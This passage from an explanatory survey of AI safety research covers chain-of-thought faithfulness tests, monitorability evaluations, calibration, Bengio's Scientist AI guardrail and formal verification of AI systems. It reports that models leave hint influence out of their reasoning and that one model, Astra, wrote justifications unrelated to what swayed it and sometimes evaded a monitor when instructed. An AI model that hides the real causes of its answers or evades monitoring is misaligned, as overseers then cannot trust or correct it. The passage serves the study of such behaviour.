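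Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

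Small differences between these rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Whether users see the models' working notes or only their final answers matters more. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the notes acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did.

A model's written reasoning can mislead in other ways. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that invented a derivation for an answer they had been given, and others that made a mistake in their written steps but corrected it before the final answer without writing the correction down. In another study that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in 94.6% of cases and helpful ones in fewer than 2%.

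Hint tests mostly use questions that a model could answer without writing anything, so its written reasoning doesn't have to contain the real cause of the answer. But when a task is too long for a single pass, the model has to keep its intermediate results somewhere, and the text is the obvious place. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and a later study in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A long derivation is therefore better evidence of how a model solved a hard calculation than of why it preferred one treatment to another.

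This reassurance weakens as models do more in a single pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. It also reports results on tests that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In these tests, Astra performs a task, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the record and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score rewards correct detections and penalises false alarms.

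Astra's written reasoning gave the second model less to go on than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty. The difference shrank when Astra and Sol wrote equally long texts, but it remained on medical questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that seemed unrelated to the opinion. However, Astra's final answers to those questions cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

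People can read less of a model's computation than before. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* connects this decline with "recurrent depth", a design that loops information through the network's layers. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed it to more intelligent models rather than to any change in architecture.

One remedy is to make a program carry out the written steps. In a method called Faithful CoT, which Young describes, a language model translates a question into code, and an interpreter computes the answer from that code. The code therefore shows the steps that produced the answer after the translation. This works for arithmetic and logic puzzles but not for questions that nobody can put into code.

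### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence turn out to be true. Ordinary training encourages calibration, because a model that predicts the next token well has to give each possibility roughly the right probability. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points before it was trained as a chat assistant and 7.4 points afterwards.

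The confidence a model states in words is less reliable. OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA test gave several models short factual questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. Their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy in every case, although by less for the larger models. Asking the same question many times worked better. For o1-preview, the share of attempts that gave the same answer was close to the chance that the answer was right.

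The way tests are scored may be part of the reason language models guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always improves the expected score. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing helps only when the chance of being right is above 75%. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, though most users would be better off with GPT-5-thinking-mini.

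Both models are now old, but the incentive remains wherever developers use such tests. Reasoning can help when the possible explanations are clearly specified, as in Filbry and colleagues' made-up science, but real problems don't come with a complete list of hypotheses.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to build calibration in from the start. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, each with a posterior probability. Another would answer questions by averaging over the theories.

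Scientist AI would treat text as evidence rather than something to imitate. A language model that has read many claims that a burglar alarm was false may repeat them. Scientist AI would consider different explanations for those claims, including that the alarm was false and that the burglar was lying.

One use would be as a guardrail for other AI systems, blocking any action whose probability of causing harm is too high. A 2024 paper by Bengio and others, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, shows how this could work even when nobody knows which theory is true. If the true theory starts with a probability of 10%, there is at most a 1% chance that misleading evidence will ever push it below 0.1%. The guardrail can therefore use the highest estimate of harm from any theory whose probability is still at least 0.1%. If one theory has a probability of 98% and implies that an action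 has a one in 10,000 risk of harm, while a rival has a probability of 2% and implies a 30% risk, the guardrail would use 30%.

This guarantee holds only if the true theory, or one that makes the same predictions, is on the list. The list must also be reasonably short. If the true theory starts with a probability of one in a trillion, the guardrail has to account for any theory that keeps at least a hundredth of that, and one of those theories will probably predict disaster from almost any action.

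Exact inference over so many theories is also infeasible, so Bengio's team would train a network to approximate the posterior. They expect the approximation to approach the exact posterior as training and computing power increase. But more computing power does not correct a bad prior, as Izmailov and colleagues found when a nearly exact Bayesian average did worst on damaged photographs. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million to develop the idea.

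### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Halpern, starts from logic instead. It proposes a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that world model. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

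A warehouse robot that can detect a person 5 metres ahead might have the specification that it never hits anyone who is standing still. In the world model, the robot starts braking at once and slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. A robot moving at speed v with deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so at 4 metres per second it needs at most 4 metres. A proof checker could confirm that, under this model, a robot limited to this speed always meets the specification.

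On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second. It would then need 8 metres to stop and could hit someone. The proof would still be valid, but it would describe a warehouse with a dry floor. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the world. Dickson adds that the most serious threats involve things like human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model precisely and whose present state nobody can fully measure.

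Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They allow the world model to be incomplete and to cover a range of possibilities. If the model assumes only the weaker braking, the robot is still safe at 3 metres per second, but its deliveries are slower. They also suggest checking the model against observations while the system runs, and switching to a simpler, safer mode when the two don't match. That would work if the robot detected poor braking during an ordinary stop, but not if an emergency was the first sign of the wet floor.

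The objection applies to testing as well, since a thousand successful trials on a dry floor don't show what will happen on a wet one. With a formal model, a safety inspector can at least find the assumption about braking. This is a considerable advantage for robots, power grids and medical devices. It helps much less with a general assistant, because nobody has written a formal specification of "does no harm", and advice given to one person can affect another in ways no current model covers.

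Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on these ideas that Dalrymple designed. The greatest progress since 2024 has been in writing proofs, as the work on open-source libraries and Signal showed. In that work, the world model describes a processor, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. As far as is publicly known, neither proposal has yet produced a general-purpose system with the intended guarantees.
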